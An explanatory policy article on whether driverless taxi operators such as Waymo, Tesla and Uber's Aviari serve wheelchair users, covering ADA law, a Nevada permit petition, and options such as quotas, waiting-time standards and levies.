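Drivers who turn away disabled passengers break American law, but the law is harder to enforce against the company that runs the app. In November 2026 the US Justice Department sued Lyft under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), according to ABC News' *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities* (2026). The department accuses Lyft of failing to train and monitor drivers who refused "hundreds, likely thousands" of people with service animals, wheelchairs or other mobility devices, and wants $53 million for those who complained. One of them, Jodie Simon of Nevada, says several drivers in a row refused her because of her wheelchair. Lyft disputes the allegations and says its policies require drivers to take service animals and foldable mobility devices.

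The ADA gives less protection when a vehicle cannot carry a passenger's powered wheelchair, which does not fold. Federal rules forbid taxi companies to refuse disabled people who can use their cars, or to charge them more, but do not require the companies to buy accessible cars. A company may therefore be within the law even if none of its cars can carry a powered wheelchair, although a driver who refuses a folding one may be breaking it.

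By contrast, a taxi company that buys a new van must make it accessible or show that wheelchair users get an equivalent service, judged by waiting time, fares, area, hours, ease of booking and capacity. This could matter for Waymo because journalists call its new Ojai a van. If a court agreed, Waymo would have to show that its service is equivalent.

The ADA also requires businesses to make reasonable changes to their policies. techyes' *Uber wheelchair accessible service judge ruling ada* describes a 2022 case about Uber's lack of wheelchair-accessible service in some cities, which federal judge Richard Seeborg decided in Uber's favor. But he rejected Uber's argument that it had already done its "fair share" elsewhere, and held that the court must consider whether each proposed change is reasonable, so wheelchair users have to argue about cost city by city.

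In Britain, the driver of an accessible taxi has a personal legal duty to carry and help wheelchair users. Nobody has that duty in a driverless taxi, so the permit has to place it on the operator.

### Sending a human driver instead

Waymo meets its duties to people who must stay in their wheelchairs by finding them a human-driven vehicle. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Waymo, these riders can book one in the app. In Phoenix they have to call customer support, which orders it for them. In Las Vegas the company gives them the phone numbers of three taxi firms.

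These arrangements differ in who is responsible if the vehicle does not come. If Waymo takes the booking, it has a record of the request and can find out how long the passenger waited, but if the passenger phones a taxi firm, Waymo may never learn of the request. A deaf wheelchair user who could have used the app may also find it difficult to phone.

Wheelchair users can pay far more if they have to find a vehicle themselves. In *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (Girnus, 2026), Kelsey Brickl described trying to arrange a ride from the Las Vegas airport to the Strip with her 388 lb powered wheelchair. One private transport company quoted $373 each way. Another would have charged $254, but could not take a wheelchair over 300 lb. She and her husband changed hotels and paid $1,000 for an arrival package that included transport. A taxi with a ramp should have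 charged her the ordinary fare, so her experience shows what private transport can cost when the concierge cannot find such a taxi.

Wheelchair users wait longer partly because accessible vehicles are scarce, so the nearest free one tends to be farther away. If free vehicles are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest is 1/(2√*d*) miles, where *d* is the number of free vehicles per square mile. In an area of 100 square miles, the nearest of 100 free cars would be half a mile away on average, and the nearest of four free accessible vans would be 2.5 miles away. Wheelchair users would then wait about five times as long, even if the vans' drivers accepted every booking at once.

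### The petition against Waymo's Nevada permit

The Nevada Transportation Authority approved three driverless taxi companies on 20 August 2026. It allowed Tesla up to 5,000 vehicles in the first year, and Waymo and Uber's subsidiary Aviari up to 1,000 each. The companies had to meet several conditions before carrying passengers, including rules on accessibility and discrimination, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

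Brickl filed her emergency petition six days later. She argued that Waymo had not arranged alternatives for passengers its cars could not carry, and asked the authority to reconsider the permit and pause the rollout. Fitzgerald reported that Waymo had no contract in Nevada for accessible rides at the time. The company said it would comply with the state's requirements and told Girnus it was considering going beyond them, but did not explain how.

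Nevada's requirements are weaker than the dispute suggests. A company must let passengers say that they need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. If it cannot provide one, it must direct them to an accessible alternative, "if available". The law does not require a contract with the other provider or set a maximum wait. It forbids the company to charge disabled passengers extra for its own driverless rides, but the ban does not cover rides in another firm's van. Waymo now gives out three phone numbers, which is probably enough to comply.

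The authority never ruled on Brickl's argument about access. Its spokesperson told Girnus that only a party to the case could challenge the decision within the agency, and that anyone else had to go to court. Brickl, who lives in New York, said her disabilities made emergency litigation in Nevada unrealistic, and she called the barriers "deliberate and circular".

She has a point that the process is circular. Las Vegas taxi companies tried to become parties to Waymo's case in July. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) contains the order refusing them. Objectors could ask to become parties only at a hearing, and the commissioner in charge had not called one because he found no valid legal objection. So anyone whose objection the commissioner rejects cannot become a party, and only a party can ask the authority to reconsider.

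Brickl might have done better if she had objected before the vote. The taxi companies relied mainly on rules that do not apply to driverless services, and on incidents in other states. The commissioner replied that the criteria for issuing a permit did not include an applicant's past safety record. Brickl's complaint would have been harder to dismiss because it concerned a duty in the driverless taxi law itself. The state's administrative code (Nevada Legislature, 2026) also allows formal complaints, which can lead to a public hearing and interim relief if there is probable cause.

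The petition did not stop Waymo's launch. *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (Chen, 2026) reported that the service opened to the public on 14 September, at first around the Strip.

Enforcing the access duty now would be difficult. Nevada's driverless taxi law lets the authority fine a company or suspend its permit for a violation that is wilful and endangers public safety. Failing to tell a wheelchair user about an accessible taxi may meet neither condition. The authority's best chance to enforce the duty was therefore the check it made before issuing the permit, and its spokesperson would not tell Girnus what that check involved.

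Nevada bars cities and counties from setting special rules for driverless taxis but lets airports set their own conditions. The companies need permission from Clark County's aviation department to serve the airport, so the department could require accessible rides on the route that Brickl could not book. The state health agency may also hire driverless taxi companies to take patients to appointments, and could put the same requirement in its contracts.

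### What the companies have promised

In July 2026 India Herdman, a policy adviser at Tesla, told the city council in Washington, DC, that the company was developing an automated vehicle for wheelchair users in Texas. She was speaking at a hearing on a bill to allow driverless taxis. According to PCWPlus' *Kerekesszékeseknek készít önvezető autót a Tesla*, she said Tesla would design the vehicle to be accessible from the start instead of converting an existing model, but gave no launch date.

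Tesla's current taxis are Model Ys, which cannot carry anyone seated in a wheelchair. *特斯拉确认开发轮椅无障碍自动驾驶汽车* (IT168, 2026) reports that Tesla's new Cybercab has Braille labels and seats at wheelchair height, but passengers still have to move out of their wheelchairs. The accessible option Tesla added to its app in autumn 2025 referred people to other companies.

Waymo has long said that the difficulty lies with vehicle makers. A representative told the magazine *New Mobility* in 2022 that Waymo was building "a driver, not a vehicle". In July 2026, according to Girnus, Waymo told a committee of the same Washington council that it could not find an electric vehicle that was both fully wheelchair accessible and suitable for its equipment. That may be true of vehicles already on sale, but the carmaker Zeekr developed the Ojai specifically for Waymo, so Waymo had a chance to ask for a ramp.

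Designing a new vehicle does not guarantee access either. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox built its vehicle from scratch, but Fitzgerald reports that it cannot take wheelchairs. Cruise showed a wheelchair-accessible prototype in 2023, but General Motors stopped work on the underlying vehicle the next year. The Minnesota vans have carried wheelchair users for years, with an operator aboard to fasten the straps.

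Uber has the most useful experience, because it already offers human-driven accessible vehicles in several large American cities. Brickl told Girnus she had found no evidence that Aviari's driverless cars would take powered wheelchairs, but she thought Uber's existing network distinguished it from Waymo.

### Whether a promise should bind the company

Companies often point to support from disabled people when they enter a new place. When Waymo announced its plans for Las Vegas, the Las Vegas Review-Journal quoted an official of Best Buddies in Nevada, a charity for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. She welcomed the company and said Waymo's support would help the charity grow. For its Dallas launch, Waymo (2026) quoted Epilepsy Foundation Texas, which described itself as a partner.

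These endorsements are not necessarily misleading, since many blind people and many people with epilepsy can use Waymo's cars. Brickl objects that the company talks about "accessibility" in general while leaving out people like her.

If a company uses a group's needs to argue for a permit, the regulator should make serving that group a condition of the permit. A company that cites blind riders should have to keep its app and pickups usable for them. One that cites disabled people in general should have to serve wheelchair users too. Otherwise the company benefits from the argument even if nobody in the group gets a ride. A regulator could turn Tesla's statement in Washington into a permit condition with a deadline, and require the company to provide human-driven rides until the new vehicle arrives.

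Every large operator should have a basic duty to serve wheelchair users, and any specific promises it makes should also be binding. If a rule applied only to companies that made promises, companies could stop mentioning disabled people. It would also punish Tesla for announcing a vehicle while sparing a competitor that planned nothing.

A stronger objection is that the duty could delay a service that blind people can use now. It would do so if it required driverless vehicles with ramps, because hardly any exist, but it need not if companies could meet it with human-driven vans. If a van and driver cost $50 an hour, keeping ten accessible vans on duty in Las Vegas for 18 hours a day would cost Waymo $9,000 a day. If its 1,000 cars gave 20,000 rides a day, the vans would add 45 cents to the cost of each ride.

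### Quotas, waiting times and levies

A fleet quota is easy to check, since an inspector can count ramps. London requires every black cab to be wheelchair accessible. But a small quota still means long waits. If the accessible vehicles are as busy as the others, the formula above gives these results:

| Share of the fleet that is accessible | Distance to the nearest accessible vehicle, compared with the nearest vehicle of any kind |
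|---|---|
| 4% | 5 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times |
| 25% | 2 times |
| 44% | 1.5 times |
| 100% | The same |

A quota also cannot ensure that the ramp works or that someone is there to fasten the wheelchair. A company that runs only driverless vehicles cannot meet the quota until someone builds a driverless vehicle that can carry wheelchairs.

A waiting-time standard measures what passengers experience and lets the company choose between ramps, human-driven vans and a contract with a taxi firm. New York City has let ride-hailing companies either send accessible vehicles on a quarter of their trips or use a dispatcher that meets set waiting times. However, a standard needs honest records. A company that only hands out phone numbers has no record of requests, so it should have to take the booking itself and count every request that fails. The fare should also match the driverless fare, or people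 will stop requesting rides.

A levy can fund accessible rides but does not by itself provide them. California charges ordinary ride-hailing companies ten cents a trip to pay for accessible services. At that rate, Waymo's 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026 would have raised about $150,000. The 2022 travel survey implies that roughly 0.5% of Americans have a travel-limiting disability and use a motorised wheelchair or scooter. If they took 0.5% of the rides, the levy would provide about $20 for each of their rides. If each accessible ride needed a $50 subsidy, the levy would have to be about 25 cents a trip.

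For a large operator, the best rule at present is a waiting-time standard with equal fares. A company that misses the standard should pay more for each failed request than the ride would have cost to provide, and the money should go to accessible taxis and paratransit. Those taxis need support because driverless cars could take their other passengers. Suppose an accessible taxi carries 20 passengers a day, two of them in wheelchairs. If driverless cars take six of the other 18, the driver's income falls by roughly 30% and he may quit, leaving both wheelchair users without a ride. Waymo could then comply with Nevada's law by directing people to a taxi firm with no accessible taxis left, because the duty applies only "if available".

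A 20-car service could not afford its own spare vans as easily. Keeping one van on duty for 18 hours would cost $900 a day, or $4.50 for each of the service's 200 daily rides. It would do better to share vehicles and drivers with the local paratransit agency. If it receives public money as a service for people who cannot drive, it should also buy some vehicles with ramps from the start. Otherwise, taxpayers who use wheelchairs would be helping to pay for driverless rides they could not take.
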